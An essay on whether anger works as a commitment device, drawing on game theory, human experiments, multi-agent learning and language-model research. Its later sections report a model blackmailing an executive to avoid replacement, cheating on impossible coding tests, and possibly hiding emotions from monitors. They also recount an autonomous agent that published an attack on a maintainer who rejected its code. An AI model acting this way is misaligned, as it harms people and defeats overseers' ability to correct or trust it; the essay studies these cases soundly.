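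In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Someone who cooperates therefore either has preferences that differ from the payoffs in the table or is playing a larger game, in which an earlier move fixed her disposition and revealed it to her partner. A theorist has to include that move and explain why she couldn't reveal one disposition and act on another, rather than assume that dispositions are transparent.

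Ross and Dumouchel think Frank nevertheless noticed something real. On their view, emotions are social signals rather than inner states of individuals, and they get their meaning from culturally evolved conventions. People use them to settle which game they are playing, so emotions can work as commitment devices in *assurance games*, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

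The earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show the difference. Suppose guilt lowers the value of cheating a cooperator from 5 to 2. You now prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, which is worth 3, but still prefer to defect against a defector. If the other player feels the same, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a friendly signal can help you both choose cooperation. Neither of you has a reason to lie, because neither would gain by cheating. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination*, a conference paper that also criticises Frank's model, suggests that such conventions can also let bargainers show how strongly they care about something.

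The objection weakens Frank's account more than Friedman and Singh's. Their vengeful player never acts against her preferences, since she wants revenge after a betrayal and takes it, and their model includes the chance that her partner misreads her. But impostors are also a problem for Ross and Dumouchel's alternative. If some people feel no guilt, cheating is still worth 5 to them, so they have good reason to learn to give the friendly signals.

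Frank replied the same year, defending what he called sincerity detection. Ross and Dumouchel's rejoinder, *Sincerity is Just Consistency*, appeared alongside his reply. If sincerity is only consistency, people would have to judge it from past conduct, and a stranger's face would be of little use.

### How well people read one another

Frank had tested sincerity detection in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Their 99 participants talked for 30 minutes in groups of three strangers, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each, but if only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The players could promise to cooperate, but they were free to break their promises. They then predicted one another's choices. Their 198 predictions were right more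 often than chance would explain, although anyone who planned to defect had reason to seem cooperative.

The accuracy expected by chance in such experiments depends on how many people cooperate. If two thirds do, someone who predicts cooperation every time will be right two thirds of the time without being able to tell who will cooperate.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies. The first found no evidence that people could predict better than chance. When they combined their results with those of Frank and colleagues and two other teams (702 participants and 1,368 predictions in total), people predicted better than chance overall. Some participants in the new studies already knew each other. Sparks and colleagues also doubt that students at the same university ever treat such a game as completely separate from their later dealings.

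Manson and colleagues got a different result when they kept the game secret until after the players had talked. They had 105 students talk in groups of three strangers for ten minutes, then asked each of them to keep $3 or transfer it to another member of the group, who would receive double. Students made the transfer 66 per cent of the time. They earned $1 for each correct guess about the others' choices, but guessed no better than chance. An earlier study had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfish play, but these didn't predict who would keep the money. People who watched the conversations on video without knowing about the game did slightly better, but only reliably when judging the opposite sex.

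Frank's participants may therefore have been detecting lies about a decision they had just discussed, which is different from recognising a trustworthy kind of person. Deterrence depends more on recognising character, because a thief has to judge the trader's temper before the theft and is unlikely to have spent half an hour talking with the trader first.

These experiments are also about cooperation, whereas a vengeful disposition shows itself only after someone does wrong. *Predictably Angry* tests something closer to vengefulness. The experimenters photographed people before telling them that they would play the ultimatum game, then showed observers pairs of photographs in which one person had gone on to reject a low offer and the other had accepted one. The study concluded that facial cues provide a credible signal of destructive behaviour. Because the players didn't yet know about the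 game, they had no reason to look fierce for the camera. The study is therefore a good test of whether temper is visible in people's faces, but a weaker test of whether observers can tell when someone is only trying to look dangerous.

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) reported that people offered more to an actress who demanded 70 per cent of a dollar if she looked angry. They concluded that angry expressions are honest signals that make threats more credible. In an Association for Psychological Science account, Reed explains that faces are harder to control than words. But the experimenters had trained the actress to look angry. The result shows that people believe angry faces, which would also help someone who was faking anger.

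In a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Reed and DeScioli review, players who smiled more before the game were more likely to cooperate. This was true both of felt smiles, which tighten the muscle around the eyes, and of smiles without that movement, which are easier to pose. Difficulty of faking therefore can't be the whole reason smiles are informative. The people who saw the smiles weren't clearly more likely to cooperate in return, perhaps because they distrusted the smiles or saw a chance to exploit someone friendly.

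### Whether machines are easier to read

People have to judge a trader's temper from his face, his voice and what they have heard about him. With a machine, they may also be able to read its code, search the logs of its past decisions, measure its internal activity or even experiment on a copy. Suppose a thief robs a copy of the warehouse machine 300 times in simulation, and it pursues him every time. He can then be about 95 per cent confident that the machine would pursue at least 99 in 100 such thefts. He could not test a human trader this way, because the trader would remember the earlier robberies.

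But a machine's owner can also show thieves one program and run another. The owner would save $300 on each theft by displaying a program that always pursues and installing one that writes crates off. A thief who has studied the displayed program still has to work out whether it is the one guarding the crates, and whether anyone will retrain it before he arrives. On the earlier figures, theft stops paying once the chance of pursuit is above one third, so the display deters him if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is genuine. But if nobody checks which program is running, he may reason that the owner has installed the cheaper one.

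The test could mislead him if the machine can tell a simulation from a real warehouse. A machine that wanted a fierce reputation could pursue every simulated thief and let real ones go when pursuit meant a loss. Its displays of anger would be no better evidence. Frank's argument relied on facial muscles that people can't fully control, whereas a program can usually produce an angry message as easily as a calm one.

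Measurements of internal activity might replace those muscles if they detected states the machine couldn't fake. They would stay reliable only as long as nobody trained the machine to change them. An owner with the same instrument could keep retraining the machine until it registered as vengeful, even if it hadn't become vengeful, and the reading alone would be enough for the owner. Birds shaped the Viceroy's wings similarly, by eating the Viceroys that looked least like Monarchs.

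Friedman and Singh's model suggests that if machines' dispositions turn out to be easy to recognise, mild retaliatory ones should be enough to deter betrayal. If their dispositions are almost impossible to recognise, selection should favour machines that never accept a loss to take revenge, unless they deal with the same partners often enough to build up a record.

Many copies of one program could share such a record. If a company runs 10,000 copies of the warehouse machine, thieves who learn that one copy let a robber go have reason to try the others. The company is then in the same position as Friedman and Singh's small group. It would save money each time a copy wrote off a crate, but it would also put the reputation of all the other copies at risk, so it has a reason to make the threat real. Unlike the group, the company can change every copy directly, so it doesn't need to demand a vengefulness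 of 3 to get 2.

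## What agents trained from scratch in shared environments learn

A company can program its machines to pursue thieves even at a loss. It is less clear whether machines would learn to retaliate without being programmed to or having read about people who do. Researchers have studied this by putting simple agents together in simulated worlds where they can help, cheat or attack one another.

If a designer writes anger into the agents, an experiment can show whether anger helps them, but not whether they would have acquired it. Experiments that start with several temperaments and let the successful ones spread can show which does best against the others. Retaliation by agents built without any emotional parts would be much better evidence for the game-theoretic view.

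### Emotions that designers build in

Lloyd-Kelly (2014), in *Modelling Emotions and Simulating their Effects on Social Interactions in Agent Systems*, gave agents anger and gratitude and had them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against leading programs from Axelrod's tournament, to see whether they would do better than tit-for-tat. The agents had different "emotional characters", some more tolerant or more responsive than others. He also made agents admire successful neighbours, to see which characters would spread and whether those characters raised the whole population's scores. But he decided what would make an agent angry and what it would then do, so even a clear win for the angry agents would show only that he had chosen a good rule.

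At Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built in something closer to envy and guilt. Groups of five agents learned by trial and error to collect apples in a simple video game. Each apple was worth 1, but the agents learned from an adjusted reward, using a formula that economists had developed to describe people's dislike of unequal results:

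own reward − (α/4) × (total by which others are ahead) − (β/4) × (total by which the agent is ahead of others)

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt. An agent could also fine another, which cost it 1 and cost its target 50.

Suppose an agent has 2 apples, one of the others has 10 and the remaining three have 2 each. With α at 5, the value that gave the best results, and no guilt, its adjusted reward is 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8. If it fines the leader, it drops to 1 and the leader to −40. It is now behind only the other three, by 1 each, so its adjusted reward is 1 − (5/4) × 3 = −2.75. A selfish agent would have lost 1 by doing this, but the envious agent gains 5.25. (In the game itself, the comparison used a fading record of recent rewards.)

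In one of the games, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. Selfish learners picked too many and ruined the orchard. One envious agent among the five was enough to prevent this, because it fined the others when they took too much. The group still lost a lot to fines, as human groups often do in punishment experiments.

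Envy didn't help in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Fines can discourage greed, but they don't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned while the rest picked apples. But guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most of the group had to be guilty for this arrangement to last.

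When the experimenters delayed the signals of envy and guilt, the benefits disappeared. Overpicking empties the orchard slowly, so a learner has trouble connecting the loss with apples it took hundreds of moves earlier, whereas envy makes an agent respond immediately. This result somewhat supports Frank's idea that emotions make up for short-sightedness, although the difficulty here is learning what causes what, and a better learner might not need these signals.

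These agents weren't angry in the sense used here, because they responded to anyone who was ahead, whether or not that agent had done anything wrong. In a smaller experiment, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one started with twice as many. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples, but gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents never pressed it, but envious ones did even though the richer agent had wronged nobody, which is closer to spite. Hughes and colleagues left open whether learning agents would evolve such preferences if nobody built them in.

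### Letting selection choose guilt

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, studied a similar question about guilt. They supplied six strategies for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and let agents copy neighbours who scored well. Guilt in this model is only a loss of points after defecting. Some agents keep defecting despite the loss, while others switch to cooperation. Some lose points whenever they defect, while others lose them only if their partner also loses points for its own defections. Checking the partner takes away a few more points.

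The table applies these rules to three of the strategies. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Guilt takes away 2 points, and checking takes away 0.1 after each defection. Both guilty strategies defect in the first round, lose the points for guilt, and then cooperate. Each row shows one strategy's score over ten rounds against each of the others.

| | Guilty, checks partner | Guilty, doesn't check | Never guilty |
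|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty, checks partner** | 6.9 | 6.9 | −1 |
| **Guilty, doesn't check** | 7 | 7 | −11 |
| **Never guilty, always defects** | 0 | 18 | 0 |

If every agent checks, one that doesn't check saves 0.1, so guilt without checking spreads. Defectors can then exploit the agents that don't check and take over. Checkers can in turn invade the defectors, because they earn 6.9 whenever they meet each other and lose only 1 when they meet a defector. The cycle then starts again.

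In a population where everybody meets everybody, guilt without checking died out. Guilt with checking did well only if checking reduced an agent's payoff by little, and it did best when guilt reduced the payoff by about as much as cooperating did. If guilt takes away less than that, agents do better by defecting and feeling guilty than by cooperating. If it takes away much more, unconditional cooperators start to replace the guilty agents, and defectors then exploit the cooperators.

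Guilt did better when agents dealt only with their neighbours. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, guilt with checking dominated even when guilt reduced an agent's payoff by up to about eight times as much as cooperating did, provided that checking reduced it little or not at all. Guilty agents formed clusters and mostly met one another, which protected them from defectors. Even guilt without checking became common in networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few, if the benefit of cooperation was high enough. But when Cimpeanu and colleagues raised that benefit on the grid from 2 to 4, agents that always cooperated and never felt guilt dominated under a wide range of conditions.

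Checking whether a partner is sorry works because the agent then withholds cooperation from partners who aren't, so part of the benefit comes from a tendency to retaliate. The six strategies did not include tit-for-tat, so the results don't show whether guilt adds anything to plain retaliation. The agents also never defected by mistake, although mistakes are what make contrition useful in other models.

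In the model, guilt always loses an agent points, and its partner can see the loss. But according to Science News, Rosenstock also pointed out that a chatbot loses almost nothing by saying it is sorry, so a machine might feign remorse and then offend again. The report also notes that the simulations didn't model how guilt first appears. They began with equal numbers of all six strategies, four of which already included guilt.

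### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) trained agents without building in any emotion. In a game called Gathering, two agents moved around a grid and earned a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no reward. Each agent learned separately, treating the other as part of its surroundings.

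After 40 million steps of training, agents fired a lot when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose one apple appears every five steps and two agents share them equally, so each gets one every ten steps. If it takes ten steps to hit a rival twice, the attacker gives up one apple. Removing the rival for 50 steps gives the attacker five extra apples, but removing it for five steps gives only half an apple. If apples appear faster than one agent can pick them up, the attacker gains nothing by removing the rival.

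Agents with larger neural networks attacked more often in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Greater ability therefore does not always make agents more hostile. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks more easily learn the harder skill in each game, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating a hunt in Wolfpack.

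This is unprompted aggression, but there is little reason to call it anger or even retaliation. The experimenters counted how often agents fired, which doesn't distinguish a first attack from a response to one. The networks also had no memory and chose each move from the current view, so an agent could respond to a rival standing near the apples but couldn't hold a grudge about something the rival did a minute earlier.

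### Learning to retaliate

Agents can learn real retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but usually not with ordinary learning methods. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Future rounds counted heavily enough for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

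Learners start with roughly random strategies. Suppose your partner cooperates half the time, whatever you do. You lose 2 a round on average by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so you learn to defect, and so does your partner. Once you both always defect, neither of you sees any evidence that cooperating could work better. You would both be better off with strategies that retaliate, but nothing in the learning process leads you to them.

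The remedy was to make each agent take account of how its partner would learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its own strategy θ₁ to increase its expected total V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking the partner's strategy θ₂ as fixed. The new method, called LOLA, increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. That change depends on θ₁, because your strategy determines what your partner gains by changing its own. If you answer defection with defection, your partner's next step will be towards cooperation, which is good for you. A LOLA agent can therefore discover that retaliation is a way of teaching.

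| Pair | Average result per round | Play consistent with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.06 | 81.0% |

A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner lost 1.28 points a round and its partner lost 1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners paired with each other. In a more complicated game, agents gained 1 point for any coin they picked up, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, that agent lost 2. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate their partner's strategy from its moves instead of reading it directly.

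*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat, but points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, and so doesn't allow for the partner trying to shape it in return. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several later methods designed to correct this and other weaknesses.

Bowen Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, got ordinary learning agents to retaliate by changing what they experienced in training. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Baker had pairs of agents share their rewards during training, by an amount that varied from game to game. Each agent received only a noisy estimate of that amount, and the noise differed between the two agents.

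In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player loses 2. If two agents share their rewards equally, they have a common goal and should both always cooperate. If they share nothing, each does better in any single round by defecting. An agent that doesn't know whether rewards are shared can learn something about this from its partner's moves, so it has a reason to respond to them.

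Baker then tested the agents with no sharing and no blur. They cooperated with one another and defected against a program that always defected, whereas agents that had trained selfishly defected against everyone. The agents needed different information to learn to reciprocate. When both received the same blurred indication, they ended up always defecting. In a later version of the paper, Baker added that letting agents sometimes want to harm one another during training made them learn about reputations much more reliably, though he gave no figures.

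Selfish learners therefore didn't learn to retaliate just because they lived among others and retaliation would have been useful. Defenders of the game-theoretic view can reply that those learners weren't very effective, since they ended up with nearly the worst result available to a pair. In both studies, most of the agents that did well retaliated. This is a fair point about retaliation, but not about vengeance. In these games, retaliating by defecting also protects a player from being exploited, and no agent had to accept a lasting loss to punish a partner it would never meet again.

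It is also debatable how spontaneous the behaviour was. Foerster and Baker didn't write retaliation into their agents, but each designed the training to encourage it. Natural selection had no such designer, although animals, like Baker's agents, do meet partners with varied and uncertain interests.

The agents in these experiments were tiny by today's standards. Researchers still use Gathering and Cleanup, but in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) language models write the programs that control the players. If those programs retaliated, the models might have learned to write them that way from human text.

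### Telling an emotion from a strategy

To find out whether an agent that learns to retaliate has anything like anger, an experimenter would have to look for effects that a strategy for winning the game wouldn't have.

One possible test for anger is whether an agent that has been cheated treats its next partner more harshly. An angry person sometimes takes it out on somebody blameless, like the handyman who hit his thumb and turned on his apprentice. But an agent that has just met a cheat may also have good reason to be wary. If it thinks that its population contains either 20 or 80 per cent cheats, with equal probability, it should put the chance that its first partner will cheat at 50 per cent, and raise that to 68 per cent for the next partner if the first one cheats. The experimenter would therefore have to make sure the agent knew that the new partner came from a different population,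 and then see whether the agent was still harsher than usual.

A second test is to let the agent punish at a loss in a round it knows is the last. Suppose it can give up 1 point to take 4 from a partner that has just cheated it. An agent that retaliates only to improve its future score should keep the point. If it punishes the partner, that is some evidence of vengeance, but it might also be following a habit from training in which there was always another round. The experimenter could rule this out by including many known last rounds in the training. But ordinary learning would then tend to remove vengeance too, since every such punishment lowers the agent's reward and comes too late to deter anyone in that game. A learner that accounts for how its partners will change between games, as LOLA agents do, could in principle learn to punish anyway.

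Baker kept an agent out of a three-player game until the final step, while it watched the others, and then had it play one of them for the first time. The agent defected more often against a partner that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated, which is good evidence that it had kept track of a stranger's conduct. But the test doesn't show that the agent would give up reward to retaliate, because defecting in that game gains an agent 2 points whatever its partner does. The agent also had no way of knowing that the step was the last. The envious agents that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples come closer to retaliating at a loss in one respect, since they gained no apples by it. They didn't lose any either, though, and their designers had given them the envy.

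Anger should also affect decisions that have nothing to do with the offence. In Gneezy and Imas's experiment, angry people did worse at a contest that required clear thinking. The LOLA agents that played the prisoner's dilemma couldn't show such an effect, because their five probabilities determined only whether they cooperated. To show it, agents would need several kinds of decisions to make and some memory of what had happened to them.

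Baker trained agents in Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for only two of its three inhabitants. The agents could move, eat and attack. After training, two of them often ganged up on the third, which in some versions suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths. Baker measured deaths and alliances, but not whether an attack changed how the victim looked for food afterwards. Leibo and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues didn't test for this kind of carry-over either. Nor did they test whether agents treated blameless partners harshly, or punished others at a loss to themselves in a round they knew was the last.

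Oasis would be a reasonable place to test for anger. An agent that eats less after an attack may be watching for its attacker, which is sensible and closer to fear than to anger. An experimenter could compare it with agents that had lost the same amount of health in an accident, and with agents whose attacker had left for good. If agents' other decisions changed only after an attack, and stayed changed once the attacker had gone, anger would be a better description than caution.

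## What language models trained on human text show

Unlike agents trained from scratch, which learn from what happens to them, language models start by learning from what people have written. They could therefore acquire something like anger even if it did nothing for them and they had no ancestors who lived in groups. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A trader who has lost a crate to a thief writes a different letter from one who has lost it to a flood. A model will predict the rest of the letter better if it can detect the writer's anger from the first few lines and has learned what angry people tend to say and do.

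In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't tell it what to do in every situation, so it may fall back on what it learned about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own research, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this when he wrote that an AI would have read countless hints that people hit back. But a model can know how angry people behave without behaving that way itself, just as a crime novelist can know how murderers think without being one. The knowledge matters here only if it changes what the model does when nobody has asked it to write about anger.

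### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this knowledge inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes about 205,000 stories in all. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each layer of the network is a long list of numbers. The vector for an emotion is a difference between two averages:

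emotion vector = average activity on stories about that emotion − average activity on stories about all the emotions

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If they averaged 3 and 5 on angry stories, and 3 and 2 on all the stories, the "angry" vector would be the difference, (0, 3). The first number becomes 0 because it is the same whatever the emotion. To filter out other irrelevant patterns, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text and removed the main patterns they found there from the vectors.

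In a large collection of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages about its own emotion. A stricter test used a message in which a user said he had taken some Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changed between versions. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Since the rest of the wording stayed the same, the vectors could not have been responding only to emotional words.

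The vectors for similar emotions, such as anger, hostility and frustration, were also close together. The vectors differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, which is also the main difference found in studies of people. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by this, and expected that much simpler software might find the same pattern in the emotion words alone. The pattern shows that the model encodes how emotions are related, which a reader could also learn from a good dictionary.

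*Steering* gives better evidence that the vectors affect the model's behaviour. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a vector to the model's internal activity as it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant, and ranked the activities with Elo scores. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

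### Blackmail, cheating and anger

The researchers also tried steering in a test where the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Anthropic says the released version rarely does this.

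Strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. The text of Anthropic's summary gives only the direction of these effects, but a press report, Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, gives rates of 72 per cent with "desperate" and zero with "calm". Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, possibly because nervousness had been inhibiting it.

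Anger had a less regular effect. Moderately strengthening "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair. Revealing the secret ended its leverage over the executive, which was its only means of staying in service. This behavior fits poorly with the idea of anger as a commitment device, because the model punished the executive before he had refused anything and so left him no reason to give in. It does resemble what people sometimes do in a rage, which people have written about at length.

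In another experiment, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method could. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, rose sharply when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and fell once the trick had worked. Steering with "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. This pattern is close to a functional emotion as defined at the start.

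When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, it cheated about as much, but sometimes its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so its tone didn't reveal the desperation. Anthropic suggests that developers monitor the vectors, and warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to hide them.

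There is less evidence for anger than for desperation. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help to get more out of young, poorer customers who tended to spend heavily. That is closer to indignation on behalf of others than to anger at being wronged. None of these experiments tested whether the model's anger subsides as a person's does when someone cheats it and later makes amends.

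The vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters to the current stretch of text. If the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that stored the assistant's emotional state, although the model can recover it from earlier text. A grudge would therefore have to survive in the conversation or in notes the model kept. The researchers also say that their results don't show that the model feels anything, and that its mechanisms may be very different from a brain's. In *How emotions affect LLMs*, Stanford's Luo Lab likewise calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us about biological ones.

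### Whether any push would do the same

Pushing a model's internal activity hard enough in any direction will change its behaviour, so a change doesn't prove that the emotion mattered. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, an informal experiment on Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B, compared steering along a single "desperate versus calm" direction with pushes in random directions. It used a similar blackmail test and recorded how often the model still wrote sensibly.

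| Steering | Blackmail | Sensible output |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The random pushes made the model write gibberish, and "desperate" at double strength nearly always did too. A model that writes gibberish can't blackmail anyone, so the zeros in those rows don't show that the pushes suppress blackmail specifically. But "calm" at double strength eliminated blackmail while most of the output still made sense, which suggests that this direction had an effect beyond making the output incoherent.

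Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. With 15 runs, the rise from 67 to 80 per cent is a difference of two runs and could easily be chance, while the fall to 13 per cent is a difference of eight. The experimenter was about 80 per cent confident that the steering effect was real but only about 50 per cent confident in the emotional interpretation. Steering with a closely related direction, which predicted whether the model was about to blackmail, hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it isn't clear why.

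### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

These were staged tests, but in February 2026 something similar happened in public. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run a language model unsupervised on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the submission. The project required a human who understood each change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for newcomers.

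The agent then published an article attacking him by name. As Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. It accused him of prejudice and said he had closed its submission out of insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom". In a second article, it listed the lessons it had learned, one of which was to fight back. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, adds that the agent complained that its own change had sped up the code by 36 per cent, while one of Shambaugh's had sped it up by only 25 per cent. A day after the attack, the agent published an apology, saying it had "crossed a line".

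The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments on its submissions, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have responded to the later complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". Taken literally, one clause of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but it sits between denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

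The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God". The file instructed the agent to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it was right, and not to let humans or AI bully it, but also not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned revenge or attacks on individuals. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. A person may have written the combative parts, or the agent may have added them, perhaps after spending time on a social network for AI agents.

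Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent. Records of the agent's activity, which Shambaugh analysed in another post, show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The articles came too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand. This is good evidence that software wrote them, but it doesn't rule out a short private message telling the software to retaliate. There are no public logs of the operator's messages, and nobody has verified the operator's account. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so the public doesn't know which one wrote the attack.

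If the agent did act alone, it wrote the article in response to what it described as a wrong and tried to harm the person responsible, which looks like anger or even vengeance. But Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the attack a form of bargaining. The agent also gave up little to attack him, since a language model can write a blog post in minutes.

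The agent's apology is also hard to interpret. Anger that works as bargaining should end when the other side makes amends, but the agent apologised even though Shambaugh hadn't accepted its code. It may have done so because the operator had told it to be more professional, or because the attack was making maintainers less willing to deal with it. Or it may have followed a pattern from the internet, where people often write a furious post about someone and apologise the next day.

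### Quarrels on Moltbook

We can learn little from one agent's outburst about how agents usually behave. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments made over a month by 148,000 agents on Moltbook, the social network where MJ Rathbun had spent time. They used a language model to label many of these, along with material from Reddit for comparison, and counted only explicit antagonism towards another participant as conflict.

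Conflict was about as common in agents' posts on Moltbook as in people's posts on Reddit, but far less common in agents' comments than in people's. Quarrels on Moltbook usually didn't grow in the comments the way they tend to on Reddit. Most hostile comments by agents got no reply, and most of the replies to the others were neutral.

The agents may have been restrained, or they may just not have talked to one another much. Nearly two thirds of posts got no comments, and replies to replies were very rare. A feud needs two participants who keep answering each other, so most insults on a site like this would go unanswered even if the agents were hot-tempered. To tell restraint from inattention, Feng and colleagues would need to compare how often hostile and friendly comments got replies.

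Hostility clustered within discussions. When a post was hostile, 13.7 per cent of the comments on it were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent otherwise. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9 per cent of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1 per cent otherwise. Hostility may have spread from one comment to the next, as one would expect of models that continue a text in the style in which it began. Some topics may also have provoked each participant independently.

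Agents also objected when others broke the customs of their communities. More than half of all posts were automated messages for trading a digital token, and these flooded communities devoted to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, and about a third of these posts were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached. Complaining takes little effort, though, and is very different from punishing someone at a real loss to oneself.

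People may also have directed some of the agents' actions. Shambaugh mentions an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

### Language models in repeated games

In a game, researchers can control what an agent knows and what it would gain by retaliating. Akata and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 was very unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round.

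This looks like a grudge, but it would also score the most points, because the partner was a simple program that went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, GPT-4 would get 5 points a round by defecting against this partner and only 3 by forgiving it. Akata and colleagues point out that defecting can be the best choice when a player knows that its partner will always cooperate and how many rounds there will be. A partner that retaliated would make a better test, because refusing to forgive it would lower GPT-4's score.

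Other early experiments showed that a model's cooperation depends heavily on the character it is playing. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), the experimenter told each of two copies of GPT to be either fair or selfish, then had them play five rounds. Two fair copies cooperated nearly all the time. When one was fair and the other selfish, cooperation fell below 20 per cent, and pairs seldom recovered once both had defected. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), however, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do.

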